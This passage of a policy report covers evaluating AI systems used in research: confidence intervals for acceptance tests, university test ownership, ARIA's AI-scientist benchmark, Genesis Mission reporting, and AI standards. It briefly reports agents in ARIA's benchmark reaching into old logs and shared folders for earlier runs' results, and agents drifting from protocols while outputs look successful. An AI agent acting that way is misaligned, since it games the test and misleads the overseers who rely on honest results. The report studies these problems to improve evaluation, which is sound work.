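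Checks during use should cover intermediate steps. In *Puzzles to Paradigms*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn of "procedural drift", in which an agent departs from the intended protocol even though its final output looks successful. For example, an agent might skip the correction for head movement and still produce a plausible brain volume. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Inside PNNL's Lab-Wide Push for Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) describes a stricter safeguard, in which scientists must confirm that an agent's actions or conclusions are sound before the work continues. Requiring confirmation makes sense before an expensive or irreversible step, but requiring it at every step would use up most of the time the agent saves.

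Some developers change a model without telling users. To catch this, the group could rerun 20 of its tasks every week and investigate whenever the system fails four or more. If the true success rate had dropped from 95% to 80%, a weekly run would trigger an investigation about 59% of the time. If the rate were still 95%, a run would cause a false alarm less than 2% of the time.

### Why 51 out of 60 may not be enough

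Suppose the group sets a pass mark of 80% and the system gets 51 of 60 tasks right, or 85%. That looks like a pass, but another 60 tasks of the same kind might have given a lower score. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed share correct, n is the number of tasks and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.85 and n = 60, the interval runs from about 74% to 92%. The system's true success rate could easily be below 80%, so the test has not shown that it meets the pass mark.

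If the group ignored this uncertainty and accepted any score of 48 or more, a system with a true success rate of 75% would pass about 23% of the time. The group could instead require the lower end of the interval to reach 80%, which takes 55 correct answers. A system with a true rate of exactly 80% would then pass about 1% of the time. But the stricter rule would also reject good systems, since one with a true rate of 90% would pass only 44% of the time.

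A sensible compromise allows three outcomes. The group permits the use if the system gets 55 or more tasks correct. It rejects the system if 41 or fewer are correct, because the whole interval then lies below 80%. If the score is from 42 to 54, staff may use the system but must check every output, and those checks provide more tasks for a second test. The group should fix the size of the second test in advance, because a poor system will eventually pass if the group can keep testing it.

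With about 250 tasks, a score of 85% would clear the 80% mark. Running the same 60 tasks four times would not do the same, because the repeats show how much the system varies from run to run but add no new cases. Sixty tasks from 12 patients would also give less information than the formula assumes.

Serious errors need separate attention, because even a system that made none in 60 tasks could still make them in 5% of tasks. Robot tests have similar uncertainty. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* calculates that 90% success in 70 trials gives a 95% interval of 80.5% to 95.9%, and that narrowing it to roughly two percentage points either side takes about 1,000 trials.

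### Who should own the test

The research group should define what the system will be used for and supply the correct answers for the test tasks, because it knows the work. A small team in the university's research computing service or library should hold the tasks, run the tests and keep the error log. The head of research could settle disputed cases and approve uses that affect patients or dangerous equipment, after hearing from the existing ethics and safety committees. Whoever buys the licences should have no say in whether a system passes.

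Pacific Northwest's arrangement is riskier in this respect. Its Center for Robotics and Autonomy is responsible for checking that autonomous experiments are sound, but its director wants autonomy to "touch every experiment in five years". The laboratory invests more than $5 million a year in that expansion. A centre with such a target will find it hard to delay a system that passes only some of its tests, so someone outside the centre should decide whether to delay it.

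Few small universities could afford their own evaluation team, but they could share much of the work. Argonne has put its tools for writing and reviewing questions on GitHub, where anyone can use them. If five universities each contributed 50 comparable tasks, they would have 250, enough for a score of 85% to show with reasonable confidence that a system's true accuracy is above 80%. Each university would still need a short test on its own data, because a system could do well on average and still fail at one site.

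Universities could share physical experiments too. The University of Chicago's *AI-powered robotic labs at UChicago, Argonne receive $20 million NSF grant* describes PoLARIS, a robotic polymer laboratory that researchers elsewhere, including those at poorly equipped institutions, will operate remotely. It should run 100 to 300 experiments a day once complete. A small chemistry department could use some of that capacity to test the materials an AI system recommends and a random sample of those it rejects.

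### Does local testing improve outcomes?

Hospitals have the most relevant experience, because many buy the same predictive software and use it on different patients. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a medical records software company, had supplied the model to hundreds of US hospitals. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team measured 0.63. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had revised the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it.

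This is strong evidence that a local test can reveal failures that don't appear in a developer's figures, and that publishing the result can help other users. It doesn't show that patients do better at hospitals that run such tests. The nearest evidence comes from Kaiser Permanente, which built a warning system from its own patients' records and introduced it in stages at 19 hospitals. In 2020 Gabriel Escobar and colleagues reported that, among patients who reached the alert threshold, the risk of death within 30 days was about 16% lower where the system was active. But specially trained nurses also reviewed the alerts, so nobody can tell how much of the benefit came from the nurses, the model or local testing.

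No study seems to have compared similar institutions that do and don't test AI locally. Universities could run such a study by introducing acceptance tests to departments in random order and having outsiders audit a sample of finished analyses for errors. Until someone does, the case for local testing in research depends on the reasonable inference that a group will make fewer mistakes if it discovers a bad system before using it.

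Hospitals also show that testing tends to be uneven when left to each institution. In a 2025 *Health Affairs* paper, Paige Nong and colleagues found that 65% of US hospitals in a national survey used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. Better-funded hospitals were more likely to run these checks, so small universities have good reason to share the work.

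### Keeping the burden in proportion

Researchers could fairly object that they already have too many forms to fill in. If two people each spend half an hour on every candidate task, preparing 75 tasks takes 75 hours, or about two weeks of one person's time. That is reasonable for a system that will process thousands of scans, but far too much for polishing an abstract. A slow process could also drive staff to use private accounts that the university cannot see.

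The amount of testing should depend on the harm an error could do and on how likely someone is to notice it in time.

| Use | Example | What the institution requires |
|---|---|---|
| The user reads and judges everything | Editing text, suggesting ideas, explaining code | Rules on confidential data; no test |
| Output enters the research, but staff check each item | Drafting analysis code, extracting numbers from papers | A 20-task trial by the group and a simple error log |
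| Staff check only a sample, or an error could cause serious harm | Processing thousands of scans, controlling equipment, handling patient data | The full acceptance test, with approval that expires |

A 20-task trial reliably catches gross failures, but not smaller ones. A system that is right half the time would get 16 or more of the 20 right in fewer than 1% of trials. Groups should be able to rely on another group's test if the system, type of data and use are the same.

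The scheme's main weakness is that researchers would classify their own uses, and a use can change without anyone deciding that it should. A student might begin by asking an assistant to explain some code, then let it write the code, and after a few months stop reading what it writes. A short yearly survey and a few spot checks would find some of these cases. The university should then help the group with the test it now needs, because researchers will not report such changes in the next survey if they are punished for honest answers.

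## What can research funders require, pay for and test themselves?

A funder's decision can affect hundreds of research groups, whereas a university can test only the systems its own staff want to use. Funders can test AI systems themselves, pay others to study them, or set conditions on their grants. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried running its own tests. The Genesis Mission, a US government programme to speed up research with AI, could attach conditions to billions of dollars in funding.

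### ARIA's twelve AI scientists

In autumn 2025 ARIA invited applications from teams that already had a working AI scientist. According to its *AI Scientist clarification questions*, ARIA expected to fund five or six projects and use the results to plan its later work. ARIA's *AI Scientist* (2026) reports that the agency received 245 applications, more than for any earlier ARIA call. ARIA raised the budget from £3 million to £6 million and chose 12 projects.

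Each team could receive up to £500,000 for at most nine months. Its system had to form a hypothesis, design and run experiments, interpret the results and write a report. Topics range from Alzheimer's drugs to battery life. Infobae's *El Reino Unido liderará la automatización de experimentos científicos con 12 proyectos* (2026) describes a robot chemist at the University of Liverpool that runs several experiments at once and uses an AI model that interprets images to find and correct errors.

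Two terms of the call are useful for evaluation. ARIA asked each applicant to name a "base" problem that it was confident its system could solve, and an "extension" problem that might be harder. A team that fails on its base problem therefore can't claim that success was always unlikely. The final report must also state clearly what any human did, which is a simple version of the intervention log that King recommends.

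The projects cannot show which system is best, because each team chose its own problems and a cautious team could choose an easy one. The projects are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If nine of the 12 teams solved their base problems, the 95% Wilson interval would run from 47% to 91%. The call also did not ask for a comparison with human researchers given the same money and time. The projects would be most useful to other funders if they gave detailed accounts of where each system succeeded, where it failed and how much help it needed.

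ARIA wanted the projects to start by January 2026, so most should have ended by October. On 21 November, the updates on ARIA's *AI in Science* page included no results from them. Some teams may have published elsewhere, and laboratory work takes time to write up. But so far, a funder planning a similar call for 2027 has little besides ARIA's terms to learn from.

### Five worlds with invented laws

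ARIA has published results from its own benchmark. *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes five simulated worlds based on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal inference (the study of what causes what). Each world has about five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth, and three to six simulated instruments for discovering them.

ARIA built a harness called Albert, which divides the work among five roles.

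| Role | What it does |
|---|---|
| Explorer | Takes the first readings, once |
| Theorist | Proposes several hypotheses and an experiment for each |
| Director | Chooses which hypothesis to test, and decides when to stop |
| Technician | Carries out the chosen experiment without changing the plan |
| Chronicler | Summarises old records when they become too long for the model to read |

The Theorist, Director and Technician repeat their steps until the Director submits a theory or 24 hours have passed. Separating the roles makes failures easier to diagnose. If the final theory is wrong, the records can show whether the right hypothesis never came up, the Director chose a poor experiment, or the Chronicler's summary left out an important reading.

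Each score is based on how many rules a model discovered. Models from the GPT and Gemini families compare the submitted theory with the true rules and vote on how many of those rules it contains. People have checked many of the verdicts. ARIA adds up the scores from the five worlds and converts the total to a scale from 0 to 1. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) gives the following results for two of the newest models it tested.

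| World | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | All five rules | Two rules |
| Causal inference | All but one | All |
| Ecology, genetics and physics | No more than three in each | No more than three in each |

ARIA shows the overall scores only on a chart, but the table gives an upper limit for each. If every world had exactly five rules, GPT-5.5 could have found at most 18 of the 25, a score of 0.72, and Gemini 3.5 Flash at most 16, a score of 0.64. The large difference in chemistry would be more useful to a chemist than either overall score.

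Rowstron and Chadha report a significant increase in capability over the six months before June 2026. They have tested only OpenAI's and Google's models so far, and both companies have since released newer ones. The results come from simulations with working instruments, and they do not present them as evidence of discovery in a real laboratory.

The early runs also showed that agents may look for the results of earlier attempts instead of doing their own experiments. Some tried to when ARIA left old logs or shared folders where they could reach them. This contaminates the benchmark, because a run that draws on an earlier run's discoveries is no longer an independent attempt. Rowstron and Chadha don't regard it as cheating in a moral sense, since a good investigator would look for existing evidence. ARIA now isolates each run and restricts what the agent can remember.

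### Best of three, with no penalty for false rules

ARIA runs each model three times in each world and reports only the best run. If a system has probability p of finding all the rules in one run, its chance of doing so at least once in three independent runs is

1 − (1 − p)³.

With p = 0.4, the chance that at least one of three independent runs succeeds is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. A laboratory that ran the same system once would have a 40% chance of success.

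The rule also distorts comparisons. Two systems that solve a world in 10% and 20% of runs would have best-of-three rates of 27% and 49%, which widens the gap from 10 percentage points to 22. Two that solve it in 40% and 70% of runs would have rates of 78% and 97%, which narrows the gap from 30 points to 19. The scoring rule could therefore account for some of the recent rise in ARIA's scores, but if the models had not improved at all, scores would have risen only by luck.

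Taking the best run is defensible if the question is whether a model can ever find the rules, and ARIA set out to find the limits of what models can do. It could also reflect real research when a team can cheaply tell which of three theories is right. In this benchmark, however, the graders already have the answers when they choose the best run. A laboratory with three conflicting theories would have to pay for further experiments to choose between them.

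ARIA also doesn't deduct points for false rules. If one model submits three true rules and another submits the same three plus nine false ones, both score three out of five. A chemist who received the second theory would have to work out which three of its twelve rules are true.

One remedy is an F1 score, like SciConBench's, which combines precision P (the share of submitted rules that are true) with recall R (the share of true rules found):

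F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Both models have a recall of 0.6, but the first has a precision of 1 and an F1 of 0.75, while the second has a precision of 0.25 and an F1 of about 0.35. The lack of a penalty for wrong answers also makes the best-of-three rule more lenient, because a model that guesses freely gets three chances to be right and its wrong guesses don't lower its score.

Rowstron and Chadha acknowledge most of this. Their appendix gives a similar example of a model that invents plausible but false rules, and they would like future versions to penalise false claims and to score calibration and the quality of the evidence. Much of the improvement would cost little. ARIA already has the submitted theories, so it could report the average of the three runs and count the false rules without running new experiments.

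A harder problem is that nobody outside ARIA can inspect the worlds. The agency has a good reason for keeping their details secret, which is to keep them out of training data. But three of the worlds had rules that no model found, and outsiders can't tell whether those rules were hard to infer or the instruments barely revealed them. A person or program that knew the rules could check whether the available experiments were enough to establish them, much as Wan and Zhu replayed the expert route through each task in TwinLab-Bench. Rowstron and Chadha also raise the opposite worry, that worlds built with a model's help might favour models.

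ARIA did a better job of reporting a second test, its Alloy benchmark. The system mixes 40 ingredients to make the best possible material, and each experiment after the first 15 lowers its score. Measurements are noisy, so a mixture can look excellent by luck, but the final score uses its true quality. ARIA ran every combination of model and set-up 50 times and published the full spread of results. It also wrote an ordinary optimisation program for the same task, to show what a simpler method could do.

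Averaged over many runs, Gemini 3.1 made the best materials when the models could write their own code, but it used about 159 experiments per run, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4. The best run alone would not have shown this trade-off. Gemini 3.1 would be the better choice if experiments cost very little, while GPT-5.4 might be better if each one took a technician a day. Giving the models more tools, such as code or a memory of earlier strategies, helped surprisingly little by itself.

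Funders could copy much of this. Rowstron and Chadha controlled the harness and the tasks, had no model to sell, and published the difficulties they had along with their scores. But the benchmark is not yet institutionalised by the definition used here. ARIA holds the test material and has described its method, but it has not tied any funding decision to a score, and the paper includes no commitment to a budget for replacing the worlds once models have solved them.

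### Paying for research on evaluation

Most funders have no staff who could build something like Albert, but they can pay researchers to study AI systems. The UK government's science department and UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, jointly run the UK Metascience Unit, which supports research on how science works. The unit has funded fellowships for early-career researchers who study how AI is changing research.

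Fellowships are a good way to answer questions that will still matter after the current models are replaced. A fellow could investigate how often scientists accept a wrong analysis, or whether a 20-task trial predicts a system's performance over the following year. But fellowships are a poor way to keep a test running, because a fellow has to publish something new and then find another job, and rerunning an old benchmark on new models helps little with either. Even CASP, a well-known test, nearly closed when its public grant lapsed in 2025.

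Evaluation also needs data that AI systems haven't seen, and funders are already paying laboratories to produce it. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) will spend more than $400 million on 20 test beds for experiments connected with the mission. The NSF will spend another $100 million on AI-ready datasets, which it compares to the archive of protein structures.

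The NSF could delay the release of part of those datasets, as laboratories do with new protein structures for CASP. A project that measured the properties of 10,000 materials could publish 9,800 at once and keep 200 until AI systems had submitted predictions. Other scientists would wait a short time for 2% of the data, and the laboratories would need to store it securely. Arranging this before the measurements begin would be much easier than looking for unpublished results later.

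Governments elsewhere also spend most of their money for AI in science on resources for research. The UK's AI for Science Strategy, published in November 2025 with up to £137 million of funding, focuses on data, computing power and people. The European Commission, which published its own strategy a month earlier, plans to spend €600 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, on scientists' access to computing. It has also begun a pilot called RAISE, which is unrelated to the evidence synthesis guidance of the same name.

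This spending may be sensible, because scientists need computers and well-organised data. But a government could spend all of it on schedule and still not know whether AI made research more reliable or merely increased the number of papers. To find out, somebody has to plan a comparison before the money goes out, which is harder than recording the use of a computing centre.

### What the Genesis Mission has to report

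President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), directs the department to build a platform through which researchers can use government supercomputers, scientific data, and AI models and agents. Section 6, on evaluation and reporting, requires a yearly report to the President on six subjects. The table compares each one with what a capability evaluation would need.

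| What section 6 requires | What a capability evaluation would need |
|---|---|
| The platform's operational status and capabilities | Error rates on defined tasks, for a named model and harness |
| Progress in connecting laboratories and other partners | Evidence that the same test gives similar results at different laboratories |
| The number and training of users | A comparison of people working with and without the platform |
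| Research outcomes, including measurable advances, publications and prototypes | The number of attempts, including failures, and an estimate of what teams would have achieved anyway |
| The scope and outcomes of partnerships with companies | Which companies supplied the systems, and who scored them |
| Further legal powers or support that the mission needs | Which important tests nobody has yet run |

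The department could satisfy every item in the left-hand column without testing an AI system. If its report listed 100 publications, readers couldn't tell whether they came from 120 attempts or 5,000, or whether the teams had written most of them without AI. Publications are an especially weak measure now that AI systems can produce them so easily.

The order allows for better reporting. The department could include the results of blind tests under "measurable scientific advances" and error rates in its description of the platform's "capabilities". It can do this without a new instruction if it decides to collect the results.

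The first report was due by 24 November 2026, but the order does not require anyone to publish it. That week the office of Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, issued a progress report to mark the anniversary. *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE’s Genesis Mission* (2026) describes achievements that include 300 teams working on 33 challenges, more than 70 partners and $2.5 billion in computing resources and AI tools. Those figures describe the size of the effort. It is unclear whether the progress report is also the report that section 6 requires.

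The order told the department to try to show the platform working on at least one scientific challenge within 270 days. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*, the department demonstrated it at a summit in July 2026 with a recorded video, which left some of the audience slightly disappointed. A recording can show that a workflow ran once, but prospective users also need to know how many attempts that took.

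At the same summit, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) announced commitments from more than 15 federal agencies, along with 278 projects chosen by the Department of Energy. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* (2026) reported that by November there were 297 projects, selected from more than 5,000 proposals. Gil told the same gathering that the ultimate goal was to double, within a decade, the productivity and impact of the $1 trillion that the US spends on research and development each year.

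Doubling research productivity in ten years means growth of about 7.2% a year. To check progress, the government would need an agreed measure of productivity and its value in the starting year. It would also have to separate the effect of AI from the effects of everything else that changed. Gil and the laboratory directors declined to judge the mission by any single outcome, which is reasonable for a programme that covers fusion, childhood cancer and much else. But they could still set a checkable target for each challenge.

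The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, made a similar criticism in *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, when there were 26 challenges. It argues that more concrete goals would give Congress numbers to judge the programme by. It also points out that the Manhattan Project, to which the order compares the mission, had only one goal.

### Conditions on individual grants

The mission's grant terms come closer to evaluation than its reporting rules do. In March 2026, the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2026) invited applications for about $294 million in awards. Small teams could apply for Phase I, which pays $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months. Phase II awards last three years, and the department expected them to be three to five times the size of Phase I awards.

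The Department of Energy requires a Phase I team to build a research workflow that uses AI and to include a "concrete evaluation of the potential for AI advantage". The evaluation is supposed to give the department numbers for deciding whether the approach is promising enough to justify more money. Most published benchmarks never inform a funding decision.

The team has a lot of freedom in choosing the numbers. Success may mean better predictions, faster experiments, a closer link between data and experiments, or another measure that the team proposes. Some flexibility is unavoidable, since no single test would suit both a fusion project and a biology project. But a team that chooses its measure after seeing its results can usually find one that improved. The Phase I description doesn't call for an outside evaluator or a comparison with the best method that doesn't use AI.

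Suppose a team reports that its AI system found a good catalyst in 40 experiments, when testing every combination would take 200. That is a fifth as many experiments, but if an ordinary optimisation program needed only 45, using AI instead would reduce the number by about 11%. ARIA included such a program in its Alloy benchmark, and the department could ask Phase I teams to do the same.

The timetable is also tight. The department announced most of the awards on 22 July 2026, and Phase I teams must apply for Phase II by 17 December, less than five months later. A nine-month project would have at least four months left at that point, so teams will have to apply with early results, which tend to be the least reliable. The department could make part of each Phase II award depend on the completed evaluation.

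Such conditions are unlikely to be too intrusive, because the existing ones are already detailed. Teams must combine at least two types of institution, and companies must pay at least 20% of their own research costs. The department also expects teams to put their data and models on the shared platform, where practical, with descriptions that let other authorised users find and reuse them. It could expect the same for test tasks and records of failed runs. Some other Department of Energy grants are already specifically for evaluation, notably those for laboratory robots.

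Asking for a proper comparison is also unlikely to deter applicants. The department funded fewer than 6% of the proposals it received, and ARIA funded about 5%. With that much competition, a funder can set this requirement and still have plenty of good projects to choose from.

A better objection is that strict conditions could discourage ambitious work. A team whose next grant depends on passing a test will choose a problem it expects to solve. ARIA's pair of problems partly avoids this, because a team can fail the harder one without embarrassment. A funder could go further and judge the evaluation by its quality, so that a team would get credit for carefully showing that AI did not help.

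### A budget share, staggered access and published failures

Funders could set aside a fixed share of each AI programme for evaluation. One percent of the $294 million call would be $2.9 million, more than four times the yearly NIH grant that CASP depended on. One percent of the full $5 billion would be $50 million, although some of the agencies' commitments may be hard to convert into cash.

Part of the money should stay with the teams. Five percent of a $500,000 award is $25,000, which would cover the two weeks of staff time needed to prepare the tasks for a full acceptance test, with some left for computing. The rest would be more useful in a common fund, because a small team has no reason to write test questions for other people or keep them up to date. A fixed share may be too much for a project that only edits text and too little for one that runs a chemical plant, so the funder should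 be able to adjust it.

Staggered access would show whether a platform helps researchers. A funder often cannot give everyone access on the same day, and it could use the delay to make a fair comparison:

1. Choose the teams, and agree with each one on a milestone that it should reach within six months.
2. Give a random half of the teams access to the platform at once.
3. After six months, have assessors who don't know which teams had access judge whether each milestone was reached.
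4. Give the remaining teams access.

With 278 teams, 139 would start immediately and 139 would wait. If 50% of the waiting teams and 67% of the teams that started immediately reached their milestones, the comparison would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would probably miss a smaller benefit. A programme with 12 projects, like ARIA's, could detect only a very large effect with this design.

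The waiting teams could still buy AI models from a company, so the comparison would measure what the platform adds to the tools scientists already have. A government needs to know this when deciding whether to keep paying for the platform. A six-month delay is serious in a nine-month project, so the design would suit three-year awards better. The department can no longer do this for the first group of Genesis projects, because their awards came with access to the platform, but it plans further calls.

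Funders could also get a comparison by selecting applications at random. The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, already uses a lottery to choose among small grant applications that have passed a quality check. But a lottery for AI grants would estimate the combined effect of the money and the AI system, because the losing teams would have neither. Staggered access separates the two effects because all the teams receive their grants.

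Publishing failures would cost less than either method. If 20 teams try to automate a type of experiment and only the three that succeed write papers, readers will see no failures, even though the true success rate is 15%. A funder could register every planned attempt and hold back the last tenth of each grant until the team has published a short account of the outcome. The payment must not depend on success, or teams would have a reason to describe failures as successes.

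The accounts would need to include the same details as entries in Brookhaven's failure atlas, as well as how much people helped. Companies will want to keep some details confidential, and the funder could allow this as long as the outcome is public. ARIA is well placed to start, because its teams already have to declare human help and it expected the systems to struggle on half of their 24 problems.

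### When a funder tests what it promotes

A funder has less reason than a developer to exaggerate what an AI system can do, because it isn't selling the system and wastes its budget if the system doesn't work. ARIA's paper shows that a funder can be candid. Ant Rowstron, the agency's chief technology officer, has publicly led its work on AI scientists, yet he and Chadha reported that no model found some of the rules and published the weaknesses of their own scoring.

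A funder that has promised results has less incentive to publish disappointing ones. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that Gil was lobbying Congress for a larger budget as the mission's first year ended. Both chambers had rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft recommended a ceiling of about $468 million for work related to the mission. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that an executive order alone cannot provide new funding, so the programme depends on persuading legislators. A finding that AI had not helped the first teams would make that harder for the people who would have to publish it.

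The department also relies on the companies whose products its teams use. Industry has committed $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other support, and a consortium that includes companies helps set the mission's strategic direction. If the department published a comparison of two companies' models, the company whose model did worse might offer less support the following year.

The mission also does not clearly separate testing models from building them. Department of Energy slides (2026) list model evaluation as one of the jobs of the Transformational AI Models Consortium, the group of laboratories building the mission's scientific models. Developers need such tests to improve their work, but the results are weak evidence for anyone deciding whether to trust the finished models.

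A funder can limit the damage by publicly committing to the measures, comparison method and release date when it opens a call. It can then release the full records so that others can score them differently. It can also test before it makes large promises. ARIA spent £6 million on short projects and built a benchmark while it was still deciding whether to create a larger programme, so it can accept a disappointing result without defending years of spending. The Genesis Mission will have a similar chance when it decides which of its nine-month projects to fund for three more years.

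## What can standards and reporting rules settle?

Phase I teams in the Genesis Mission may choose their own measures of success, so their evaluations will be hard to compare. Standards would help, but people use that word for four different things. A standard can define terms, describe how to run a test, list what a report must contain, or set the score a system must reach. Research bodies could settle some of these now, but others would soon be out of date or have no good basis.

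| What the standard fixes | Example | Ready for AI used in research? |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | What counts as an "AI system" | Mostly |
| Test procedure | Adjust instructions on one set of tasks and score on another | General steps only |
| Reporting rules | Every paper names the model version and harness | Yes, for a short list |
| Pass mark | The system must get 80% of tasks right | Only for one defined use at one institution |

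### Agreeing on words

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published its first agreed guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Some of its terms differ from those used elsewhere, but a reader who knows the differences can translate. The network uses "evaluation" for a set of tasks given to a model, and notes that others call this a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the whole activity. It calls adjusting prompts and settings to bring out a model's abilities "capability elicitation", whereas the US standards agency NIST calls this "performance optimisation".

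How a standard defines a model affects what gets reported. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft NIST standard for describing datasets and models, defines a model as only its architecture and parameters. This excludes the filters that companies often supply with a model. The draft also excludes complete AI systems, because NIST considers documentation practices for those less mature.

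A research body that adopted only this draft would miss much of what affects a result. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from different harnesses, but a description of the model would be the same for both. The meanings of "model" and "system" are settled enough for a journal or funder to require authors to distinguish them, even though there is no agreed way yet to describe a whole system.

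### Agreeing on how to run a test

NIST's main guidance on test procedure, AI 800-2, is still a draft. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. By mid-November, NIST had listed no final version among its news items. The draft is voluntary, and its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

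The Network built on this draft and made parts of it more specific. NAAIMES warns that one of the most common and damaging mistakes is tuning prompts on the same questions used for the final score. It suggests using a handful of questions for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the reported result. With 60 tasks, that would leave about 15 for the result. A system that got 13 of the 15 right would have a 95% interval from about 62% to 96%, too wide for most decisions. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of tuning questions usually matters more. A small laboratory should therefore tune on a few extra tasks and keep most of its tasks for scoring.

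Other steps in the guidance would suit almost any evaluation of a research tool. Evaluators should run each task several times, report uncertainty and keep full logs. If an AI model does the grading, they should compare a sample of its grades with human grades. They should also record which company ran the model, because the same model's capabilities can differ materially between providers.

However, the Network excluded agents that use tools over long tasks, expert assessments, uplift trials and the interpretation of results. Many decisions about AI in research depend on these. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members will work on further practices, particularly for agents. Until they do, a standard procedure for testing AI scientists would be premature.

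The NIST draft also has a gap in what it measures. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that evaluators concentrate on accuracy and neglect reliability. Suppose two systems each average 70% on 100 tasks. One always solves the same 70 tasks, while the other has a 70% chance of solving each task. If a laboratory runs every task five times, the first system succeeds every time on 70 tasks, but the second does so on only about 17 (0.7⁵ = 0.168). Staff could learn which tasks not to give the first system, but they would have to check all of the second system's work.

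The Princeton researchers based their comment on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models. Accuracy rose steadily from models released in early 2024 to those released in late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call their findings preliminary, and they used few benchmarks. Still, repeated runs are the only way to tell the two systems above apart, so any standard procedure should include them.

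A second NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), is more flexible. It sets out a four-stage method that an organisation can use to design an assessment for its own purposes. Marks (2026), a compliance consultant, approves of the decision not to give every organisation the same list of tests, but warns that managers may turn the framework into a checklist. The flexibility suits research, where a protein laboratory and a history department need different tests. However, two organisations could both follow the framework and produce results that nobody can compare.

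### The ISO and IEC documents

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint subcommittee, SC 42. NIST hopes to speed up this work with "zero drafts", which it develops in public and then hands to the US committee that deals with SC 42. The committees may reject or rewrite the drafts.

| Document | Subject | Status |
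|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | AI concepts and terms | International standard, 2022 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI work | International standard, 2023 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Applying software-testing standards to AI | Technical specification, November 2025 |
| NIST zero draft on documentation | Describing datasets and models | Public draft, July 2026 |
| NIST zero draft on testing | A framework for designing tests | Outline in 2025; task group named in May 2026 |

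According to ISO (2025), the testing document gives requirements and guidance for applying an existing series of software-testing standards to AI, with tests chosen according to the risks. It is a technical specification, which has less standing than a full international standard and which ISO uses for subjects that are still developing. SGS, a certification company, called it the first milestone in a series (*Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series*, 2026), so the set is far from complete.

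NIST's draft on testing is at an earlier stage. NIST described the outline as an overarching framework that would fit with ISO/IEC testing standards and asked readers to point out anything not ready for standardisation. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026) lists a task group for this draft as one of the six in the agency's AI consortium.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an auditor found suitable policies, responsibilities and risk reviews at a company. A university could easily misread it as evidence that the company's product analyses brain scans correctly, but would still need test results to know that.

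### Why a general pass mark is out of reach

The US government has a centre that tests AI systems, but not mainly for their value to science. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its duties, which include helping industry write voluntary standards and leading evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as those relevant to cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations when it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

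DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that the centre developed with Scale AI, shows why it is hard to set a pass mark. A high score can mean both that a model is useful to chemists and that it is a security risk, so no single pass mark would work for judging both. Scale tested about 30 models on the 600 questions. FedScoop reports that the models were generally about 50% accurate and that the best reached about 67%. These are Scale's own figures, and outsiders cannot check them because the questions are private. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the government has to interpret the results and make the policy decisions.

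Even where everyone wants a high score, there is little evidence on how high it needs to be. Cochrane had to base the recall limits in its trial of screening tools on an opinion survey. A national body that set one limit for all research would have even less evidence. A laboratory can choose a pass mark for its own acceptance test because it knows what the output is for and what the consequences of an error would be.

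Another part of NIST has started to produce comparisons that research groups could use even without a common pass mark. Its AITE programme tests models on data their developers have never seen (NIST, 2026). A research group supplies an unpublished dataset and a task, and receives measurements of how well leading models perform. NIST publishes the scores with their uncertainty. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the first subjects are quantum science, genomics and public-safety video.

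AITE started in July 2026 with three tests and results for one model, and NIST warned against assuming that early scores predict performance elsewhere. AITE is promising for the neuroimaging group, which could offer a task based on its own protocol. The group would first have to find out whether it may send patients' scans to NIST.

### Four qualities of a good evaluation

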